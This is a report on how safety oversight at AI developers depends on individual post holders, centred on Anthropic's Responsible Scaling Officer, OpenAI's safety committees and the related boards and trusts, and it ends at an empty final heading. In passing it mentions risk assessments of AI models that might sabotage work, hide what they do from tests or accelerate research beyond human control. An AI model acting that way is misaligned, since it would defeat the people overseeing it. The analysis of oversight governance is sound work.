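# Key-person dependence and succession in AI developers' safety oversight posts

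## Who oversees safety at AI developers, and how a safeguard comes to depend on one person

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July 2026 after two years in the job. OpenAI made Saachi Jain interim head while it looked for a permanent replacement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

Companies that build the most capable AI models have to decide, for each new model, whether it is too dangerous to release or even to continue training. Many publish a safety framework, a policy on how they assess severe risks from these models and make that decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe" harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The dangers OpenAI tracks most closely are help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI that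 speeds up AI research faster than people can control it.

METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. The policies started as voluntary promises but have since acquired legal weight. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

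### Three decisions that take judgment

A safety framework calls for decisions on whether a model is dangerous, whether the protections around it are adequate, and whether the company may release it.

OpenAI assesses the dangers of its models against written thresholds. A model reaches the "High" level for biology, for example, if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Staff run automated tests with preset warning scores and compile the results into a report. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or recommends a deeper investigation. If the model has crossed it, staff write a second report, which lists the ways the harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the remaining risk. SAG judges whether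 the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The company's leadership decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk.

Test scores alone do not settle whether a model has passed a threshold. OpenAI writes that a threshold finding reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) concedes that the company's assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", because the science is still developing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Its recommendations for the industry therefore ask developers for a strong argument that a model is safe, and Anthropic admits that, as a result, developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

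In August 2026, OpenAI had to make such a call about whether Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. That level covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI weighed test results and expert assessments and announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By September 1 it had more evidence, and it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

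Someone had to choose "cannot rule out" as the standard of proof, because the Preparedness Framework defines the capability but doesn't say how certain staff must be before they treat a model as having it. A less cautious reader of the same August results could have waited for September's. The choice had considerable consequences. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in mid-August, reports that the company had already extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, and that many research workloads stood idle until they could meet a stricter security standard. The company estimated that monitoring took roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

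Anthropic's own history gives reason to doubt that tighter drafting could remove the need for judgment. Its earlier policies tied each level of capability to a set tier of protections, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic came to regard fixing the protections for distant levels in advance as "overly rigid". It also saw a perverse incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would trigger expensive measures or a halt. Someone still has to decide when a firm rule applies, and that decision is harder when the consequences are stricter. The third version of the policy, from February 2026, dropped the tiers for future models, so more now depends on the people who judge the arguments.

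### Who makes the decisions

An oversight post is a position or committee that has a duty under a safety framework to review, approve, block or report. Its holder is the person who occupies it at a given time.

Anthropic has the clearest example of a single-person post. Its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is responsible for carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy and shares the final decision with the chief executive. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an independent group of trustees with power to elect Anthropic directors, oversee them. OpenAI relies on its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) for advice and on its board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) for oversight. Google DeepMind's framework leaves the decision to an unidentified "appropriate governance function", though Google (2026) names a Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases.

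| Developer and framework | Who advises | Who decides | Who is told or can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Internal experts draft a Risk Report; other staff and usually outside experts comment | The chief executive and the RSO. The board and the LTBT must also approve if the case leans heavily on the risks other developers' models already pose | The board and the LTBT receive the decision, the report and the internal comments |
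| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | SAG | The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates | The SSC can review decisions and require reports; the board can reverse a decision |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Internal experts, and external ones as needed | An unnamed "appropriate governance function"; for model releases, the Launch Review forum, according to Google | Unnamed corporate governance bodies review changes to the framework |

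The three texts differ most in how far an outsider could use them to hold anyone accountable. A reader can tell which two people at Anthropic must agree. At OpenAI, one executive makes the final decision and may hand that authority to another. SAG cannot block a decision by withholding its advice, because the leadership may decide without it. Google DeepMind added a governance section to its framework in April 2026, but the section names no post. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the section as "thin". Someone at Google DeepMind holds these responsibilities, but a reader cannot tell from the public text when that person changes.

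Four other large developers publish frameworks. In April 2026, Meta replaced its earlier policy with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes as a more rigorous version. Under the earlier policy, staff could take findings at any stage to a centralized review involving senior decision-makers. Amazon has a Frontier Model Safety Framework. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) dates from February and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) from June 30, and both companies say they expect to revise them significantly.

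An AI developer writes the document that creates its safety oversight post, so it can change or remove the post by revising that document. In August 2026, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which goes back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The table also leaves out most of the people who do the work. Heidecke's old post was head of safety systems, and OpenAI's rules give no one under that title a vote on a release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document on legal compliance, mentions the post only in a list of those who may propose changes to the framework. Yet according to The Next Web, Heidecke's work included the evaluations for dangerous capabilities, the kind of evidence on which SAG and the chief executive rely. A change in such a job can therefore alter the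 evidence that decision-makers receive, even when no one's formal authority changes.

### Four things a holder brings to a post

Key-person dependence is the extent to which a safeguard stops working, or works less strictly, when one particular person leaves. The powers and duties of a role-based safeguard are written into a post and pass to whoever holds it. A person-dependent safeguard depends on one individual's standing, knowledge or convictions. Most real safeguards combine the two.

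The holder of a safety oversight post needs the formal authority to give or refuse approval and to demand information. The holder also needs to know the models, the tests and their weaknesses, and the company's past decisions and the reasons for them. The holder's standing with colleagues determines whether engineers report bad news early and whether executives accept an unwelcome answer. When the written rules leave room for judgment, the holder relies on personal conviction to decide where to draw the line.

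An invented case shows how a person's departure affects these four differently. Under the only release rule in a developer's framework, no model above the biological threshold can be released until the Safety Release Officer finds its safeguards adequate. Ruth Calder has held the post for three years. When outside testers extract weapons advice from a new model in 4 of 500 attempts, Calder refuses to approve it and asks for another round of testing. The head of research complains but delays the launch by three weeks. The extra round reveals a general method for getting past the safeguards, and the engineers fix the flaw.

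Six months later Calder resigns, and Tom Iyer, an able engineer from another team, takes over. When he starts, the next model has already produced the same result, 4 in 500.

Under the rule, the authority belongs to the post rather than to Calder, so from his first morning Iyer can refuse exactly what she could.

Iyer inherits only part of what Calder knew. He can read her memos and the old test reports, and the framework could have required both, along with a month in which the two worked side by side. But he will not find in them that all four of the earlier successes came from the one tester who worked in a language the others did not speak, because Calder noticed this and never wrote it down. This pattern was why she suspected there were more to find. She could hardly have written down some of what she knew, such as a feel for when a result looks too clean.

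Iyer has the same formal power Calder had, but it is harder for him to use because her standing with colleagues did not pass to him with the job. Engineers used to message Calder about odd results before anything reached a report, and they do not yet message Iyer. The head of research tolerated a delay from Calder because her earlier ones had proved justified. If Iyer asks for a three-week delay, the head of research will take the matter to the chief executive.

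Calder and Iyer also interpret the word "adequate" differently. Calder thought four successes in 500 were far too many when the harm might be a pandemic. Iyer sincerely thinks that is a good result by industry standards, says so, and approves the model that afternoon.

He has broken no rule, and an auditor who checked the file would find the right report and the right signature. Real audits can be limited in the same way. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its policy about once a year, but it covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the decisions were sound, and both Calder and Iyer would pass a review of that kind.

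The developer could have written a number into the rule, say no more than one success in a thousand attempts. Iyer would then have had to refuse, whatever he believed. But a number can lead to the problem Anthropic described with its old tiers, because someone still chooses the testers, the attacks they try and when to stop counting. Companies can also select for conviction when they appoint a successor, but the existence of the post does not guarantee that whoever makes the appointment will do so.

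The departing holder is not always right, either. Calder might have been overcautious, and a stricter successor would tighten the safeguard. Relying on one person is a weakness because the outcome depends on who holds the post, even when the right person holds it.

### From one departure to the general question

A committee can also depend on one person. SAG has several members, who serve one-year terms. But *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that in April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson described SAG's leader, Sandhini Agarwal, as "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including all decisions about which protections were necessary. This is a single statement from a press office, and it may flatter or simplify. If it is accurate, one person held much of the committee's knowledge and standing.

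It is hard to tell from real departures whether a safety team depended on its leader. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, in May 2024 after both of its leaders left. Its AGI Readiness team ended that October when its leader resigned. The teams may have ended because their leaders left, or the leaders may have left because the company's support had already weakened. Jan Leike, one of the Superalignment leaders, wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which suggests the second explanation in his case. A team can also end without losing its leader. According to The Next Web, the leader of a third team, Mission Alignment, stayed on with a new title when OpenAI disbanded the team in February 2026.

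None of the three teams was an oversight post. A framework that assigns a duty to a post creates something they lacked, a written obligation on the company that remains when any one employee leaves. The value of that obligation depends on three things that do not automatically come with it. When the holder of an oversight post at an AI developer leaves, how much of the safeguard remains, and what can the developer write down, or require of itself, to preserve more of it?

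## What a written policy gives to the post and what it leaves to the holder

Anthropic has published a job description for its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) since 2023 and has rewritten it several times. In version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic gives the RSO six duties:

1. propose updates to the policy as needed;
2. approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model, based on the company's risk assessments;
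3. review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy;
4. oversee how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets sufficient resources;
5. receive and address reports that someone may have broken the policy;
6. make judgment calls on what the policy means and how it applies.

Some of these duties leave much more to the holder than others. Anyone with access to the files can check that the RSO reviewed a contract, but it is harder to check whether the work has "sufficient" resources, because version 3.4 sets no minimum. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic at least estimated that its security standard would occupy roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees. The duty to interpret the policy affects all the others, because the RSO can decide what an unclear clause requires.

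A fixed duty is an obligation that someone can check against a date, a document or a list of recipients. For example, Anthropic has to maintain the post of RSO and publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. An open judgment is a decision on which two conscientious holders could disagree while both following the policy, such as whether a risk assessment is adequate.

Whether a fixed duty applies often depends on a judgment the policy leaves open. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses risks of sabotage or automated research well beyond those it has already analyzed in public. The 30 days start only when someone makes that determination.

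### How a Risk Report gets approved

A Risk Report is Anthropic's account of how dangerous its models are and why it considers the danger acceptable. It covers every publicly deployed model and any internal model that Anthropic thinks could be significantly riskier. Anthropic issued the first one under version 3 of the policy in February 2026. The August edition is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

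After internal experts draft the report, colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic assigned this job to "separate internal reviewers". In version 3.4, it promises only to solicit internal feedback, so the text no longer requires the reviewers to be separate from the drafters.

The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the RSO, who together make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight claims to make its case about misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers did not intend. One claim is that catastrophic harm from a severe and unknown form of misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated", and the chief executive and the RSO have to decide whether that likelihood is good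 enough.

The board and the LTBT receive the internal feedback along with the approved report. A director can therefore see which objections the chief executive and the RSO overrode, but only after they have made the decision.

The board and the LTBT must approve the report themselves only if the argument that other developers' models already pose such risks plays a "major role" in the decision to proceed. The rule is well aimed, because a company under competitive pressure will find this argument the most tempting. But version 3.4 does not give the board or the LTBT the task of deciding whether the argument played a major role or was one consideration among several. As a matter of interpretation, that decision falls most naturally to the RSO. The RSO can therefore influence whether approval by the RSO and the chief executive is enough.

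Rohan Sharma, who advises standards bodies on AI, describes these arrangements as substantive safeguards. But in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) tells investors to ask who ensures that Anthropic gets the required approvals before it proceeds, and how management, the board and the trust would settle a disagreement. The same gap exists one level down, between the chief executive and the RSO. If a decision is joint, the natural reading is that either can block it by refusing, but Anthropic has not written down what happens when they disagree.

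Anthropic can release new models between Risk Reports. The RSO still approves these deployment decisions, and Anthropic describes a new model's risks in a system card published with the release. Version 3.4 has a step-by-step procedure for Risk Reports but not for these approvals.

### How the post changed between 2023 and 2026

The first RSO's job was closer to a compliance officer's. Under version 1.0 (Anthropic, 2023), the RSO was to make sure that staff carried out the company's commitments and to report any deficiencies to the board and the LTBT each quarter. The listed duties did not include the power to approve a release.

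Under that version, test results were supposed to trigger the response. For example, a model that succeeded on 50 percent of a published set of tasks counted as showing early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic would then pause training unless the protections for the next level were already in place. Staff could still conclude that the test had been too cautious, but before training resumed, Anthropic had to write new tests and revise the policy, and the board had to approve the revision after consultation with the LTBT. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the RSO can normally accept the judgment that a model has not crossed a threshold, and the board hears about it afterwards.

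Version 2.0, from October 2024, brought the RSO into the decision. Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance because, it explained, its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Staff instead had to argue that a model was still far enough from a dangerous level of capability, and the chief executive and the RSO judged the argument. Version 2.2 kept this approach and also let the RSO, acting alone, limit further training of a model that was barely below a threshold.

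| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for the decision | Preset test results, where tests existed | An argument that the model is far enough below a threshold, or that the required safeguards work | A report on overall risk and on whether the benefits justify it |
| The RSO's part | Oversees execution and reports each quarter | Decides with the chief executive; can alone limit training of a borderline model | Decides with the chief executive |
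| The board and the LTBT | Receive test results; the board approves changes to the policy | Hear of a decision to deploy before the company goes ahead | Hear promptly after approval; must approve if the comparison with other developers plays a major role |
| Staff reports of violations | Anthropic promises a procedure by the next safety level | Go to the RSO, or to a director if they concern the RSO | Go to the RSO or another recipient, including an executive who does not report to the RSO |

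Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed the RSO's power to limit training and moved the duty to tell the board about serious violations from the RSO to the company as a whole. It also gave staff a second place to take complaints, so the handling of complaints now depends less on who the RSO is. Under a footnote in version 2.2, Anthropic would follow the RSO's or the chief executive's reading of an ambiguous passage and then try to clarify the passage in the next update. Version 3.0 dropped that footnote. The RSO still interprets the policy, but a reading can now more easily remain unwritten and be lost when the person who made it leaves.

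### The succession from McCandlish to Kaplan

The post has changed hands at least once. In October 2024, Anthropic announced that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, would succeed its chief technology officer, Sam McCandlish. Both are co-founders. McCandlish had held the post for a year and overseen the policy's initial implementation, and would continue to focus on his work as chief technology officer. Anthropic gave no other reason for the change in the announcement and did not describe a handover there.

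Anthropic also said it was opening a position for a Head of Responsible Scaling, who would coordinate the many teams needed to comply with the policy and keep revising it. It named no candidate and set no date. Version 3.4 of the policy does not mention this job. But if the Head of Responsible Scaling does most of the daily work, that person, rather than the departing RSO, will have much of the knowledge a new RSO needs.

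Version 2.0 took effect with the same announcement, and Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy. Anthropic (2026) still lists the shortfalls on its page of policy updates. Staff had finished one set of evaluations three days late. They had also replaced the placeholder tasks in the autonomy tests, although on one reading the policy required a formal update first. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic concluded that these shortfalls posed minimal risk. The new version doubled the interval between evaluations to six months.

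The late evaluations violated a fixed requirement, which anyone could confirm by checking the dates. Whether replacing the tasks violated the policy depended on how someone interpreted it.

The succession gives little evidence about key-person dependence, because Anthropic changed the job at the same time as the holder. If its decisions became stricter or laxer after October 2024, an outsider could not tell whether Kaplan or version 2.0 of the policy had caused the change. The handover was also about as easy as a handover can be, since McCandlish stayed at the company and could answer questions.

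Kaplan is probably still RSO in December 2026, but the evidence is indirect. Version 3.4 of the policy gives the post's title but not the holder's name. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an analysis by the blogger thezvi, lists the chief science officer among those who can veto big advances in capability, alongside the chief executive, the board and the LTBT. That fits with Kaplan still being RSO when version 3 appeared in February 2026. The October 2024 entry in Anthropic's log of policy updates does not mention the last change of RSO, so the log might not show a later one either.

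### Does the holder matter more than before?

Readers of the October 2024 announcement argued about this in the comments. One complained that the conditions for stronger safeguards now depended on the "personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan", the chief executive and the new RSO. Another replied that the two could only accept or reject a case that staff had already made. The first reader withdrew part of the complaint, conceding that the old policy had not fully specified its tests either, but maintained that it had at least aimed at objective conditions such as the 50 percent pass rate.

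Under version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Amodei and Kaplan could not simply declare a model safe. But the power to reject a case matters a great deal, because staff will learn what the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) accepts and write the next report to match. A stricter RSO would get better arguments even if they rejected few.

Anthropic's decisions now take a good deal of judgment, as its threshold for automated AI research shows. In February 2026, still under the old policy, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It admitted that ruling out a crossing took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It then redefined the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy, clarified it in version 3.1 and revised it again in version 3.4. The RSO and the chief executive propose such changes and the board approves them, so the RSO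 helps to set the threshold as well as to judge whether a model has crossed it.

Anthropic would meet the current threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it were to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research. Double the normal rate means two years' progress in one, so if models normally advance by a factor of 9 in a year, they would have to advance by a factor of 81.

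On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing as basing this finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest released model, had said that the model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's research as a whole.

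Anthropic must commission an outside review of any Risk Report that has significant redactions and covers "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes cross the threshold for automated research. The wording supports two readings of that threshold. Suppose the next Risk Report covers Mythos 5.2 and nothing stronger. One RSO could decide that no model in the report has crossed the threshold, so Anthropic owes no outside review. Another could decide that the threshold is about the company's rate of progress, which Anthropic has already declared fast enough to meet it.

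Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its policy, although readers of the older versions easily got the impression that it had bound itself. The holder therefore already mattered in 2023. Still, a revision needs the board's approval and leaves a public entry in the changelog, whereas a generous reading of a risk assessment needs only two people to agree.

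Discretion can also lead to more caution. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Resuming releases will require another judgment, and whoever is RSO then should have a say in it.

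### What holds a new RSO in check

A defender of the current policy can reply that no RSO exercises this judgment alone. The chief executive has to agree, many employees see the report, and outsiders may review it.

Joint approval gives less protection against a change of RSO than it seems to. It stops a lenient RSO only if the chief executive is stricter. The chief executive also answers for the company's revenue, so the RSO's refusal is usually the one that a safety case needs. If a lenient RSO replaces a strict one, the same chief executive will now find it easier to get approval. (The RSO's own independence is also limited if, like McCandlish and Kaplan, the holder has a second executive job.)

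Sharing the Risk Report widely does more for continuity. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. Many people therefore know what Anthropic accepted last time and can object if a new RSO accepts less. Anthropic promises to protect employees from retaliation if they report violations. But these employees have no vote, and in July 2026 version 3.4 cut the required recipients of the full text from "all regular-clearance" staff to at least 200.

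Outside reviewers can publish their disagreements with a report, and they must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Since April 2026 the LTBT has been able to request such a review and approve the choice of reviewers, which makes it harder for a lenient RSO to avoid one. A weakness is that the chief executive and the RSO have usually decided before the reviewers comment, because reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the LTBT and then have 30 days to respond. Anthropic says it will try to complete outside reviews before the board and the LTBT conduct theirs, but it does not yet require this.

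Williams and Freund think the conditions for compulsory outside review are too narrow, and conclude that Anthropic will for now be "grading its own homework". They suggest requiring board approval before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain level of capability. That would also help with succession, because several people who had approved earlier models would have to agree to a deployment along with the new RSO. The current checks would probably expose an RSO who approved much weaker reports, but in most cases they would not prevent the approval.

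### If the RSO changes a week before the deadline

Suppose a Risk Report is due on February 14, six months after the last one. The RSO resigns on February 7, and Anthropic appoints a successor the same day. The draft describes the company's models as of January 20. It concludes that a new internal model is unlikely to carry out sabotage, but two colleagues have objected that the tests may understate the model's ability to hide what it does. One chapter argues that delay would achieve little because two competitors have comparable models.

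Most of the procedure stays the same. The same experts have written the draft, and the new RSO receives it with the same objections. The chief executive and the new RSO must both approve it. The board and the LTBT then get the decision and the feedback, at least 200 employees get the full text, and Anthropic publishes a version that discloses where it has made redactions.

The successor could still reach a different conclusion about the two objections. The departing RSO might have discussed them with the testing team for a month and learned which results the team distrusted. The successor has a week to read a report that may be nearly 200 pages long, while the chief executive has followed the issue throughout. The policy gives them equal say in the decision, but the new RSO will probably rely on the chief executive and the drafters to explain what matters. Version 3.4 does not require the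 departing RSO to leave a memo explaining why earlier reports were good enough.

The fixed duties also put pressure on the successor's judgment. If the successor asks for three more weeks of testing, Anthropic will miss its six-month deadline. The draft's description of its models will also be too old to publish, because Anthropic may not publish a report more than 30 days after the date it covers. Staff would have to update the draft and perhaps add newer models. A confident RSO could avoid this by approving a report that admits the weakness in the tests, while refusing any wider use of the model until the testing is done. A newcomer may not realize this is an option, or may not want to begin the job with a refusal.

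The successor must also decide how much the chapter on competitors matters to the case for going ahead. The departing RSO might have thought it played a major role, in which case the board and the LTBT would have to approve the report. If the successor regards the chapter as background, and the chief executive agrees, the board and the LTBT will instead receive a copy after the decision has been made.

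## Who appoints the overseers and who can remove them

Anthropic could replace its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) immediately, because its policy has no rule on how to fill the post. Version 3.4 of the policy describes the RSO as "a designated member of staff" but does not state who designates that person, how long the appointment lasts, or who may end it and on what grounds.

Anthropic's Risk Reports normally need approval from two people, the chief executive and one other. At most companies, the chief executive picks senior staff and the board can object. If Anthropic works the same way, its chief executive can replace the other approver.

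| Post | Who appoints | Term | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSO | Not stated; probably the chief executive | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | One year for members | No stated protection; the leadership can also decline to reappoint |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | The board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | None published | The same board |
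| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | The existing trustees, who consult the company | One year | The other trustees can decline to re-elect |

Anthropic protects the post of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) better than the person who holds it. To abolish the post, the company would have to revise its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires the board's approval and leaves a public record. It can replace the RSO without board approval or a public record. Its promise to protect staff who report violations might not cover an RSO who refuses to approve a model, because refusing approval is not reporting a violation.

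OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to one-year terms, so a chief executive who dislikes a strict member can wait for the term to end. Membership matters even though the leadership can overrule SAG, because an overruled recommendation leaves a disagreement that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can find when it asks for reports. If the leadership fills SAG with people who share its views, the SSC will have no such disagreement to find.

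Google DeepMind's framework names no post at all, so it has no appointment rule to examine.

### What two attorneys general fixed at OpenAI

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI could still change the committee's membership and powers as it liked.

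OpenAI has less freedom now. In October 2025, it turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The OpenAI Foundation controls the corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to object to the change, subject to conditions that OpenAI accepted in memoranda with them.

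*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes two conditions in the California memorandum. OpenAI's foundation appoints and removes every director of the company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

Kolter serves only on the foundation's board, but he may attend the company's board meetings as an observer and sees the safety information its directors receive. The Associated Press noted in November 2025 that California's memorandum names only two people, the state's attorney general and Kolter. The separation between the chair and the company's board would be worth little if the next chair sat on both boards.

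The foundation's board still decides who sits on the committee. Its directors choose their own successors, and many of them are also directors of the company. Altman sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement gives stronger protection than earlier proposals did, but that for directors who sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. The foundation therefore has another director who is not also responsible for the company's results.

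OpenAI can rewrite its Preparedness Framework on its own, but it needs the attorneys general's agreement to change the memoranda. It may well seek that agreement. A scholar who has studied these structures told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised by such a request if the current arrangement made it hard for OpenAI to list its shares at a good price.

### The Trust and the founders at Anthropic

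Anthropic became a publicly traded company on November 19, 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, sets out who chooses the board above the chief executive and the RSO. Two special shares matter most, and neither gives its owner a right to profits.

The LTBT owns the Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The co-founders own the Class F share through a separate company, the Founder LLC. That share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other three directors. The public's Class A shares carry the remaining 49.9 percent, so public investors cannot outvote the founders however many shares they buy. Sharma adds that one of the LTBT's four seats needs additional approval, so the LTBT does not control its majority alone.

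*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the seven members of the Founder LLC, including Amodei and both known RSOs, McCandlish and Kaplan.

If Kaplan is still RSO, his say over the founders' share gives him a protection that the policy does not. Amodei might be able to remove him as RSO, but Kaplan would keep that say, and Amodei cannot vote the share without the support of other founders. An RSO who is not a founder would have the same written powers but none of this leverage, so part of the RSO's independence belongs to Kaplan personally and will not pass to such a successor.

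Co-founding Anthropic does not guarantee a place in the founders' voting group. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports that the filing leaves Mann out, although Anthropic still considers it fair to call him a co-founder.

The Trust could not reinstate an RSO whom the chief executive had dismissed. Popular AI reports that, according to the S-1, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They would have to persuade or replace the directors they had elected, and the directors would then have to overrule the chief executive.

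Vacancies can also weaken the Trust's majority. On October 7, before the listing, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counted only three Trust-elected directors, because one seat had been empty since May. The board also had three directors from the shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. By leaving the seat empty, the Trust had given up its ability to outvote management.

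### When founders and employees can overrule the Trust

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), Anthropic's outside lawyers described the Trust as a group of experts who would eventually elect most of the board. The next year, the essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust on terms that Anthropic had not published. In June 2026, Fortune reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust.

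The listing gave the founders and employees the decisive votes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. The employees vote through Class E shares, which count only on certain matters. Anthropic does not issue these shares to its co-founders. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the planned employee shares as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

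The founders therefore need the employees' consent, but employees may be reluctant to side with trustees against their company's leaders. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the staff revolted, and pressure from them and from investors brought him back within four days. Anthropic's employees might behave differently, especially those who joined because of its stance on safety. Still, the OpenAI case is a reason not to count on the employees to protect the Trust.

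Outside shareholders are also poorly placed to protect it. Sharma reports that investors, alone or as a group, can sue to enforce the trust agreement only after holding at least 10 percent of a defined class of voting shares for a year, and they must keep that stake until the case ends. For comparison, figures in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) imply that each co-founder owns about 1.4 percent of the company. The trustees, the company and the Founder LLC can each enforce the agreement, so a small investor would depend on one of them to act.

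### Trustees who choose their own successors

When former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke became a trustee in the summer of 2026, Anthropic said that the existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with the company". Trustees own no Anthropic shares, and the company pays them only for their time and service.

This method stops the chief executive from filling the Trust with allies, but trustees can still leave to take jobs at the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, became a trustee in January 2026 and stepped down later that year to become Anthropic's first Chief Global Affairs Officer. Anthropic said the Trust would select his successor as trustee under its normal process.

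Within months, Cuéllar had moved from the body that elects most of the board to a job under the executives whom the board supervises. A trustee who hopes to work for Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders, and a ban on owning shares does not remove that reason. There is no sign that the prospect of the job affected Cuéllar's work as a trustee.

The trustees' choices also affect what the Trust can do. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*), bringing the Trust to four of its five seats. The other three trustees come from global health, national security policy and economics. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the trustees may be well able to notice that a chief executive has mistreated an RSO, but less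 able to tell whether the RSO was right about the model.

Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, and each group of trustees picks the next. The founders' choices can therefore influence the Trust long after the founders have gone.

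### What happens as the founders leave

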